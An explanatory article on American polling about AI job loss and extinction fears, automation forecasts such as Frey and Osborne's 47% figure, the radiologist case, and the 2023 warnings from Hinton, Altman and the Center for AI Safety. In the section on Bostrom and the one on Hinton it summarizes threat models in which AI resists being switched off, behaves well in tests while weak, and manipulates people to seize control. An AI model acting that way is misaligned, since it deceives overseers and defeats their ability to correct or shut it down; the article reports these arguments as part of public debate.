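# Job loss and extinction as public fears about AI, and what has happened to jobs

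## The two fears and how each is measured

Two fears recur in public debate about artificial intelligence (AI). The first is that machines will do tasks that people are now paid to do, and many of those people will lose their livelihoods. The second is that AI will kill all humans, either because people misuse it or because AI systems escape human control. The chance of that outcome is called extinction risk.

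Through the 2010s and early 2020s, most public worry about AI concerned losing jobs to automation. Warnings of extinction reached front pages in 2023, then returned in September 2026 and dominated political debate about AI. By then, even leaders of the companies building the most advanced systems were calling for a slowdown. Large majorities of Americans still told pollsters they worried about jobs.

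Ortutay and Sanders (2026) wrote in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an October Associated Press story, that the risk of AI evading human control was becoming a more pressing concern. In the poll they reported, about 8 in 10 US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 71% of US adults said AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

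Some of the puzzle comes from the phrase "public concern", which can mean what the news covers, what people agree with when polled, or what they rank as important. Any one of these can change without the others.

### Coverage, agreement and rank

Researchers measure coverage by counting stories and sorting them by framing, meaning the aspect of the subject each story emphasizes. These counts reflect the choices of editors and reporters. A statement signed by a few dozen famous scientists can fill front pages for a week without changing many readers' minds.

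Most poll headlines report how many people say they are concerned about a danger the pollster names. Saying yes is easy, and a respondent can be concerned about many dangers at once. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens about both fears in one questionnaire between 31 March and 2 April 2026. It found that 76% were very or somewhat concerned about AI replacing human jobs, and 45% about AI causing the end of the human race. The gap was proportionally wider among those who were very concerned, at 45% for jobs and 18% for extinction.

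A big majority were concerned about AI replacing jobs, but more people were concerned about deepfakes (81%), the erosion of privacy (81%) and a decline of human oversight in decision-making (80%). YouGov showed each respondent a random ten of the possible harms. Of the fifteen harms in the published results, job replacement came eleventh by the share who were very concerned. The worry was also largely about other people's work. While 64% of respondents thought AI would reduce the total number of US jobs, 41% of those with jobs expected a decrease in their own industry, and 36% were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay.

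Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others, and both fears rank very low on it. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, people name the country's biggest problem in their own words. In September 2026, 1% named the advancement of computers and technology, a category wider than AI, and 1% named unemployment or jobs. In spring 2026 polling reported by Gizmodo, which used a fixed list, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, but it had risen further over the past year than any other.

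One poll shows how far agreement and salience can part. The Argument, an American online magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, before the September warnings. As Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. Subtraction fills in the remaining cells:

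| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Does not say it is likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

In a sample of this size, the 27% of voters who expected AI to end humanity are about 810 people, and about 60 of them, or 7%, put AI in their top two issues. Among everyone else, the share is 4 out of 73, or about 5%. Rounding makes this comparison unreliable, because the 2% of the whole sample who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two could be anything from 1% to 3%. The figures therefore don't establish that either group ranks AI higher. Even allowing for rounding, roughly nine in ten of the voters who expected AI to end humanity thought two other issues were more important.

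But "don't care" is too strong a description of those voters. They could list only two issues, so someone who ranked AI third, behind prices and health care, is counted the same as someone who never thinks about it. The 6% may also include voters who listed AI because they worry about work or data centers rather than extinction.

Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their lives. He compared it with abortion, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights nationally, would be unpopular, but it was hard to tell from them how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court did it. He may be right, but this is only an analogy. How soon people expect extinction could also explain a good deal. When YouGov asked in April 2023 about the end of the human race from any cause, 18% thought it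 at least somewhat likely within ten years and 51% within a thousand. People who expect it centuries from now can consistently worry more about immediate concerns such as this year's rent.

### What "concerned about the possibility" measures

YouGov's extinction question asks people how concerned they are "about the possibility that" AI will end the human race. The answers combine how likely people think extinction is with how bad they think it would be. Suppose concern were probability multiplied by badness on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who puts the chance at 2% and the badness at 100 would score 2. So would someone who puts the chance at 20% but the badness at only 10, perhaps because the event seems too remote to feel real. If both tick "somewhat concerned", the results don't show either person's estimates. Some respondents may only be saying that extinction would be terrible.

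In its April 2023 poll, YouGov asked 1,000 people how likely each of nine possible causes was to end humanity and, separately, how concerned they were about each. While 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, only 42% were concerned about it. For AI, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely and 46% were concerned. Comparing concern across causes therefore doesn't show which ones people think are more likely.

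Naming a cause also seems to raise concern. In the same poll, 43% were concerned about the human race ending at all, while 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the habit of judging a specific scenario more probable than the general event that contains it. The 23-point gap for nuclear weapons is too large to be noise, but the 3-point gap for AI could be.

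Smaller changes to the questionnaire made less difference than critics had expected. In an earlier poll of 20,810 adults that month, YouGov had preceded the extinction question with items about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a proposed pause in development, one of which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suspected that this lead-in primed people. In the second poll, YouGov dropped it and skipped the concern question for anyone who thought extinction by AI impossible. The total concerned was 46% in both polls. YouGov also tested three versions of the pause question, each on a random third of the sample. Support for a pause was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% with the supporters' argument and 60% with both sides' arguments.

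Few people name AI as a possible cause of extinction without being prompted. Rethink Priorities, a research group, describes a survey that asked people to come up with three possible causes of extinction by 2100. About 7% of American respondents and 11% of Dutch ones included AI. So most of the roughly 45% who express concern when a pollster raises the idea do not readily think of it on their own.

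Comparing pollsters is therefore risky. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans at the end of September 2026 were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, 28 points above YouGov's figure from the spring. But "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end", and Quinnipiac published its poll after a month of warnings, so the gap reflects the different wording as well as any change in opinion. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, so many of the 73% may not have been thinking of AI acting on its own.

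Separating the two requires repeating the same question in the same way. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that such long-run series on AI are rare.

### Exposure, displacement and augmentation

Job loss, unlike extinction, leaves records that researchers can check against the fear. People's impressions are a poor substitute for these records. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios added that research suggests the real share of losses is smaller. The difference is partly due to the form of the question, since many respondents may correctly report knowing the same worker. If 1 worker in 200 had lost a job to AI, and each respondent knew 50 workers picked at random, about 22% of respondents would know at least one who had.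 In spring 2026, YouGov asked a similar question that also covered cuts to hours and pay, and 2% said this had happened to them.

Forecasts of job loss usually start from exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If AI could do or speed up six of a bookkeeper's ten equally large tasks, the exposure is 60%. This percentage is not a forecast of what employers will do with the bookkeeper's job. Displacement means that people lose work because AI does tasks they were paid to do. Augmentation means that AI helps workers do more, or do better work, without replacing them.

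The same exposure to AI can lead to job losses or job gains. Suppose a firm has ten translators who each produce 100 pages a month, and AI lets each produce 125. If customers still want 1,000 pages, the firm needs eight translators. If lower prices bring in orders for 1,250 pages, it needs all ten, and at 1,500 pages it needs twelve. The translators are equally exposed in all three cases, but the number employed depends on how much more translation people buy when it gets cheaper.

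This is why exposure to AI can be high while the labour market remains stable. Fortune (2026) cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that over 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI. Yet US unemployment in March 2026 was 4.3%, roughly its level before the pandemic. The Budget Lab at Yale, which tracks the labour market monthly, found nothing in its exposure measures outside historical ranges or existing trends. None of this rules out harm to particular groups, which a national average can easily hide.

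### Reading a relative effect

To look for such harm, economists often compare exposed jobs with less exposed ones over the same period. The method's name is difference-in-differences. Set employment in each group at 100 before the AI systems arrive, and suppose these are the figures afterwards:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs | 100 | 94 | −6 |
| Other jobs | 100 | 102 | +2 |
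| Difference between the changes | | | −8 |

The relative effect is (94 − 100) − (102 − 100) = −8 points. This calculation uses the comparison group to estimate what would have happened to exposed jobs without AI. If exposed jobs would also have grown to 102, they are now 8 points below that level.

The relative effect of minus 8 is the gap in growth between exposed and other jobs, not the share of all jobs lost. Exposed employment fell by 6% and other employment rose by 2%, so the change in total employment depends on how large the exposed group is. If exposed jobs are a fifth of the total, overall employment rises from 100 to 0.2 × 94 + 0.8 × 102 = 100.4. If they are a quarter, it stays at 100, and if they are half, it falls to 98. The relative effect would also be minus 8 if exposed jobs grew from 100 to 101 while the others grew from 100 to 109.

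The comparison also counts workers twice when they move between the groups, once as a loss in the group they leave and once as a gain in the group they join. Suppose the groups are equal in size, and a mild recession would have taken each from 100 to 98 without AI. Because of AI, four workers then leave exposed jobs and take jobs in the other group. The groups end up at 94 and 102, as in the table, and the relative effect is again minus 8, even though AI has not changed total employment.

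The assumption that both groups would otherwise have moved together can also fail for ordinary economic reasons. If a rise in interest rates hurt software firms more than hospitals, exposed jobs would fall behind even if AI had no effect. Economists argued in 2025 over whether something like this explained payroll data on young workers. News reports can add to the confusion. Fortune, citing a Stanford study, wrote that workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had seen "a 16% drop in employment". That could mean their numbers shrank by 16% or that they fell 16% behind some other group.

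Employment can also fall from 100 to 94 without a single dismissal. Suppose 20 of every 100 workers quit or retire over the period. Employers who hire 22 replacements finish with 102 workers, and employers who hire 14 finish with 94. The difference is eight people who were not offered jobs, and in many occupations most of them will be young people looking for a first job. Layoff counts do not include them. A graduate among them counts as unemployed only if she is looking for work and has none. If she takes a job in a shop instead, she counts as employed and adds one to the less exposed group.

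## Automation forecasts and job fears from 2013 to 2022

Frey and Osborne, an economist and a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, estimated in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", but the figure was easy to read as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

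### Where the 47% came from

They started with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that rates the skills and lists the tasks of each occupation. They merged its categories to match official employment statistics, which left 702 occupations covering 97% of US jobs.

With machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions of 70 of these occupations and gave each a 1 or a 0. An occupation got a 1 only if they judged that computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They chose the 70 they felt surest about. Surveyors and cost estimators got a 1, while lawyers, nurses and hairdressers got a 0.

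To extend these labels to the other 632 occupations, they picked nine O\*NET ratings of things they expected machines to find hard. Three concern physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces), two concern creativity (originality and fine arts), and four concern other people (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). This turned each occupation into a list of nine numbers. A classifier, which is a program that finds patterns in labelled examples, then gave every occupation a score *f*. The higher the score, the more the occupation's ratings resembled those of the jobs labelled 1. A standard formula converts the score into a probability:

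P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12.

They tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, over 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. That is a good result, but it only shows that the labels fitted the nine ratings consistently. If the researchers who labelled the occupations had overestimated what robots would soon do, the classifier would have reproduced the overestimate. Because the method treated labels as fallible, an occupation's score could also differ sharply from its label, as with surveyors, who were labelled 1 but scored 0.38.

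Finally, they added up employment in every occupation with a probability above 0.7, and got 47%. Another 19% of employment fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% fell below 0.3. The cut-off matters a lot, since all retail salespeople count as high risk at 0.92 but none would have counted at 0.69. So 47% is not the average worker's chance of losing her job or the expected share of jobs lost.

Frey and Osborne thought creative work would resist automation for decades, so they gave writers (0.038), mathematicians (0.047) and graphic designers (0.082) very low probabilities of automation. They expected drivers, clerks and factory workers to be automated first. But in 2023 economists began publishing estimates of how exposed occupations are to language models, and these put writers and mathematicians near the top.

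### Counting workers instead of occupations

One bookkeeper may enter invoices alone, while another spends half the day on the phone with clients. To allow for such differences between workers with the same job title, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) redid the calculation for individual workers in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, and found that 9% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. The average across 21 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, was also 9%, ranging from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Austria and Germany.

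They started from the Oxford view of what machines could do and attached the existing probabilities to US workers in an international survey that asks people what they do at work. The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so each worker matched several possible probabilities. An algorithm repeatedly reweighted these towards the ones that best fitted the worker's answers. This gave a statistical relationship between tasks and risk, allowing for factors such as education and firm size. They used it to predict a risk for each worker in each country, then counted the workers with a risk of 70% or more.

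An invented example shows why this changes the answer. Suppose an occupation has ten workers and an average risk of 0.75. If the occupation is assessed as a whole, all ten jobs count as high-risk because the average is above the cut-off. If each worker is assessed separately, four might have a risk of 0.9 and the other six, who deal with customers, a risk of 0.65. The average is still 0.75, but only four jobs now count as high-risk, with no change in the assumptions about the technology.

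Real occupations vary like this. The Oxford probability for bookkeeping and accounting clerks was 98%, but Arntz and colleagues found that only 24% of them did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, 4% did.

Still, some of the drop from 47% to 9% is probably a statistical artifact. The original probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. Predictions from a regression usually vary less than the data behind them, so many workers would have fallen below 70% simply because the survey explained their risk imperfectly. The accountancy firm PwC made its own worker-level estimate in 2017 with a different algorithm and got 38% for the US. The OECD's own revision, given by Raphaela Hyee in an OECD publication, was lower, at 14% across countries and 10% for the US. Axios' *A respite from the robots (but a retraining emergency)* (2018) presented that 10% as a sign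 that economists were backing away from the most apocalyptic forecasts. Looking at workers' tasks does lower the estimate, but how far depends heavily on the method.

Even the 9% estimate was not a forecast of job losses. Arntz and colleagues pointed out that firms adopt technology slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and cheaper production creates demand for labour elsewhere. They expected most of the harm to fall on less educated workers.

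### What happened to the jobs at risk

*What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021) is the best early check of the OECD's automation risk estimates for 2012. It tracked employment in 38 broad occupations across 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew in every country. It grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and by 18% in low-risk jobs.

Countries with more jobs at risk in 2012 even had faster employment growth afterwards, according to the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, a policy brief on the same research. Countries differ in many other ways, so this doesn't mean automation created the extra jobs. The 12-point gap may not be due to automation either, since ageing populations need more nurses regardless of how many clerks offices need.

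Marrison's summary of the research listed clerical workers, skilled agricultural workers, and metal and machinery workers among those whose prospects had worsened. Less educated workers became more concentrated in occupations at risk of automation, but their employment rate did not fall relative to other groups, largely because their number had shrunk.

This evidence counts against a wave of mass unemployment in the 2010s. It is much weaker evidence against the Oxford estimate, which had no firm date and described what was technically possible. The data also stop in 2019, before generative AI.

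### The radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong. He told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton called it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most.

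The Oxford ranking, by contrast, gave physicians and surgeons a 0.0042 probability of automation, which made them the 15th safest of the 702 occupations. The two forecasts differ because the ranking treated all doctors as one occupation, while Hinton was thinking of one task that some doctors do. In 2025 he said that he had been speaking only about image analysis.

Ten years on, the US has about 10% more active radiologists, estimates Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. A survey by Medscape, a medical news site, put their average pay at $571,000 in 2025, up 9% from $526,000 a year earlier. (The $526,000 is a corrected figure, according to Radiology Business' *Medscape drops radiology to 3rd highest paid specialty*.) A survey by Doximity, a network for doctors, showed a smaller rise of 6.6%, according to AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation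 growth in 2025*. In May 2026, 7,469 radiology jobs were open, a fifth of them for more than 60 days.

The number of people in the profession rose along with their pay, and caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so demand must have grown as well. High pay alone could just mean that too few people were entering the profession.

Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gave the most detailed explanation. One reason is that models with good test scores did less well in hospitals. The model CheXNet beat a panel of radiologists at spotting pneumonia in 2017, but the accuracy of such tools can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. Most also look for only one finding in one type of scan. When seven US clinics adopted older software to help read mammograms around 2000, their doctors did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancers.

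Laws and insurance rules also protect the job. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Regulators demand much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover its diagnoses.

Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that time, radiologists' total working time per scan would fall by 18%, and the same staff could handle about 22% more scans. Caseload growth of 25% would more than use up the saving.

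Demand may grow partly because radiologists read scans faster. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one Vancouver hospital found that its radiologists became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. US imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa reported that no radiologists lost their jobs because of the switch.

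It is hard to know which of these reasons matters most. A reader replying to Mousa objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans, so the 36% may be out of date. The same reader thought that regulation explained more than rising demand, and that software developers, who have no such protection, should expect a different outcome. That worry seems fair, since the technical obstacles will probably shrink as models improve. Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* already credits Hinton with correctly predicting that AI would match or exceed doctors at reading some images. If radiologists keep their jobs because of the law, their experience is a poor guide to occupations without licences.

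The forecast may have discouraged students from entering radiology. US programs offered 1,478 radiology training positions in 2026, 5% more than the year before, but Radiology Business' *News Alert* (2026) reported fewer applicants. The APDR, the association of radiology program directors, counted 15.5% fewer applicants for diagnostic radiology than in 2023. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, worries that talk of replacement puts students off. If she is right, fear of AI is making the shortage of radiologists worse, though applicant numbers can fall for other reasons. Hospitals also lack the technologists who operate the scanners. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Patrick O'Donnell and Jones (2026), who both run training programs, estimate that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of roughly 600 technologists.

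### What the public said before ChatGPT

Americans worried about automation throughout this period, though mostly for other people, as they still did in 2026. In May 2017, Pew found that 72% were worried about a future in which robots and computers could do many human jobs, and 33% were enthusiastic. These were separate questions, so some people were both. Only 30% of workers thought machines were likely to do their own job within their lifetime, and 6% of adults said they had already lost a job, hours or pay because of automation.

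When pollsters asked, some people also said they feared extinction. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, 44% of Americans were worried that artificially intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race. Such warnings did not fill front pages until 2023, so the later coverage cannot be the only source of the worry.

In November 2021, Pew found that 37% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and asked that group to give their main reason in their own words. About 19% of the group, or about 7% of all adults, mentioned the loss of human jobs, making it one of the most common answers, along with surveillance and privacy. Fewer than one in ten of the group said that AI would become too powerful or outsmart people.

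### Extinction as a specialists' worry

The best-known case for taking extinction seriously was *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a system could be far more capable than humans and still pursue something worthless to them. He also argued that almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it succeed. A system much more capable than humans could therefore kill them because they were in the way or made of useful material, even if it felt no hatred.

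Bostrom argued that good behaviour in tests would prove little, because a system clever enough to understand its situation would behave well while it was weak. Engineers therefore could not count on noticing bad behaviour in early systems and fixing it. Much of the disagreement was about this argument and about whether such a system was close enough to be worth worrying about. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars.

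In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many leading AI researchers signed it. The letter didn't mention extinction, and the research agenda that came with it discussed the effects on jobs first and the control of superintelligent machines much later.

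Surveys suggest that many researchers privately gave the danger some weight. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, about a fifth of those asked. The median respondent put a 5% chance on human-level AI having an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The group AI Impacts ran a similar survey in mid-2022 and received 738 replies. The median was again 5%, with nearly half of respondents putting the chance at 10% or more and a quarter putting it at zero.

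These numbers are not very reliable. Fewer than a quarter of those invited replied in either year, and people who think about the subject a lot may have been more likely to reply. Answers also depended on how the questions were worded. In 2022, one group of respondents gave a median probability of 5% to AI causing extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Another group gave 10% to the same outcome happening because humans could not control AI, although that is only one of the ways it could happen. In 2016, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years, but thought it would take about 122 years to reach the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation. The two dates should be close, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation.

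All of this got some news coverage. Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that full AI could end the human race, and the remark was reported around the world. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed thirty years of *New York Times* articles and found that worries about losing control of AI had grown in recent years, as had worries about work. But these stories tended to appear when a famous person made a remark and fade soon after. The researchers themselves expected human-level AI to be decades away, prominent colleagues publicly dismissed the danger, and there was no product that readers could try and find alarming.

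Automation was much easier to report than extinction. In 2015 the BBC used the Oxford researchers' work to build a web page where readers could look up their own job's percentage risk. Editors could not offer anything similar for a 5% chance of extinction at some unknown date. Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists became one of the most quoted AI predictions of the decade, while his fears for humanity reached front pages only after he left Google in 2023.

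## How expert warnings put extinction on front pages in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks millions of people were using a system that could write essays and code on request. Teachers panicked first, over homework. By spring people were also worried about falsehoods, copyright and jobs, as Fortune (2023) recounted in May. Fear of extinction came a little later, and an item on the news site OODA Loop described the "whiplash" of watching public discussion go in six months from sea shanties written by chatbots to human extinction.

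### The pause letter and the laughter

The first big warning of the year covered both fears. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, which had also organized the 2015 open letter, dates this one 22 March, though it became news a week later. The letter asked four questions. Two were "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" and "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The other two concerned propaganda and nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace people.

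The word "extinction" appears nowhere in the letter. Its footnotes list Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper on how language models might affect the labour market. Under the proposed pause, other research could continue and people could go on using existing systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed at first, including Elon Musk and, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, the neural-network pioneer who founded the Quebec institute. The total eventually passed 31,000.

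Eliezer Yudkowsky thought six months was far too little. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit, and had been writing about the danger since the early 2000s. In TIME magazine on 29 March, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing data centres that broke it. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die". Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quoted him calling this "the obvious thing that would happen".

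The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the subject at the White House press briefing. He asked first about the pause letter, and the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, treated it as an ordinary policy question, pointing to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October. Then Doocy read out Yudkowsky's line and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The White House transcript records laughter, and Jean-Pierre remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy went on. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre ended by thanking him for the drama. She had mentioned a "comprehensive process" five times during the exchange.

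The laughter is weak evidence that nobody in Washington took extinction seriously in March 2023. Doocy had delivered the line as a joke, and the transcript records no laughter at his question about the letter. Jean-Pierre also said the administration was taking the matter "very seriously".

### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton signed neither the pause letter nor a milder one that 19 current and former leaders of an academic AI society published days later. He did not want to criticize companies in public while he worked for one. On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that he had resigned from Google. Metz (2023) wrote in a shortened version of that report, *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, that generative AI could already spread misinformation, could soon threaten jobs, and "somewhere down the line" could threaten humanity. Hinton said that AI "takes away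 the drudge work" and "might take away more than that", according to Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023).

Headline writers favoured the most distant of the three dangers, and Hinton soon gave reporters more to write about it. At a conference two days later, he called AI a relatively imminent "existential threat". Brown recorded his reasoning in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. If a thousand copies of a digital model are each trained on a different subject, every copy can gain what the others have learned, while people have to teach one another slowly. He expected that someone would eventually let such systems set their own subgoals, and that they would then seek control for the reason Bostrom had given in 2014. They could get it without robots by learning to manipulate people into acting for them.

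Hinton's view of computer models had changed since 2014. He had long thought them inferior to the brain, but now suspected that what went on inside them might be better. Fortune (2023) reported that he told MIT Technology Review, "I have suddenly switched my views".

The warning reached well beyond readers of technology news. Allyn (2023) played NPR listeners a recording from a conference in Beverly Hills, in which the rapper Snoop Dogg wondered aloud about "the old dude that created AI" who said it was not safe. Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and the White House contacted Hinton, according to The Decoder (2023).

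Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger had already sounded alarms about AI, but the Associated Press article *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) noted that concerns from inside the research community were attracting particular attention. Hinton made a good story because he had helped invent the technology and had left a prestigious job to talk about it. But he was 75 and had left partly because of his age, and he said he had not quit to attack Google, which he thought had behaved "very responsibly". He was also not a proven forecaster, since his earlier prediction about radiologists had not come true.

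### What Blumenthal asked Altman

On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired professor known for calling the AI of the day unreliable. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opened with a recording of a software imitation of his voice reading a text by ChatGPT. He then listed dangers that included disinformation, housing discrimination, fraud and deepfakes, and said that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was a new industrial revolution that would displace millions of workers.

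When the questions began, Blumenthal quoted Altman's written statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He told Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and repeated that job loss was his own biggest nightmare. He then asked what Altman's was and whether Altman shared his concern.

Altman had been writing about extinction, not jobs. The line comes from a blog post of February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. In the post, he called an engineered virus a more certain threat than machine intelligence but less likely to kill every human. Still, Blumenthal offered his reading only as a guess, and his open question gave Altman an easy chance to correct it.

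Altman answered about jobs, saying the effect was hard to predict. He called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" and said it was good at "tasks, not jobs". He thought it would automate some jobs entirely and create better ones. Montgomery talked about retraining. Marcus expected most of the damage to employment to come with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks), which he put perhaps 50 years away. He added that he did not believe employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what his worst fear was.

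Blumenthal let Altman respond, and Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said. He did not say that it could kill everyone, but two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement warning that AI could cause human extinction.

Blumenthal may have misunderstood, or he may have been steering the witness towards the subject he wanted to discuss. Either way, he turned an explicit warning about human survival into a question about employment. Other senators had their own priorities. Josh Hawley asked early on about AI and elections, which also came first in the title of his press release, the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023).

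Altman also proposed that the government license and test models above a capability threshold. Senator Richard Durbin called the occasion historic, because he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". GeekWire (2023) reported that Altman wanted the scrutiny to fall mainly on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own.

### Twenty-two words

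On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside other risks to whole societies "such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

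The signatories' standing was probably the main reason the statement spread. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Hinton, Bengio and the people who wrote the standard textbook on AI. It also lists professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. Nobody in Meta's leadership had signed, and neither had Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio.

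Executives normally praise their products to reporters, so a warning from the people building the systems was news in itself. Vincent told Australian readers in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the "biggest creators of artificial intelligence are screaming in unison".

The statement's brevity helped to collect such names. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". A longer statement would also have given more people a reason to refuse. The new statement made no specific request of the laboratories, whereas the pause letter had called on them to stop their most important work, and few people at the leading ones signed it.

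The Center for AI Safety also hoped its *Statement on AI Risk* would change what researchers believed about each other. The preamble mentions creating "common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks seriously. Suppose a hundred researchers are privately worried, but each assumes the others would find the worry embarrassing. They all keep quiet, which seems to confirm the assumption. If they sign together, each learns that the other 99 are worried too. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced concern only in private.

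The same brevity makes the sentence hard to interpret. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% this century and people who put it at 50% within a decade could both sign it. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war conveyed seriousness without giving a number, and readers had just lived through a pandemic and were following a war that involved a nuclear power. The center's own headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", went further than the sentence. The signatories had agreed only that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, not that the risks were equally large.

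The March open letter raised both the automation of jobs and the loss of control. The May statement addressed only extinction, and when Hendrycks named some immediate risks in the press release, he listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment, but not job loss.

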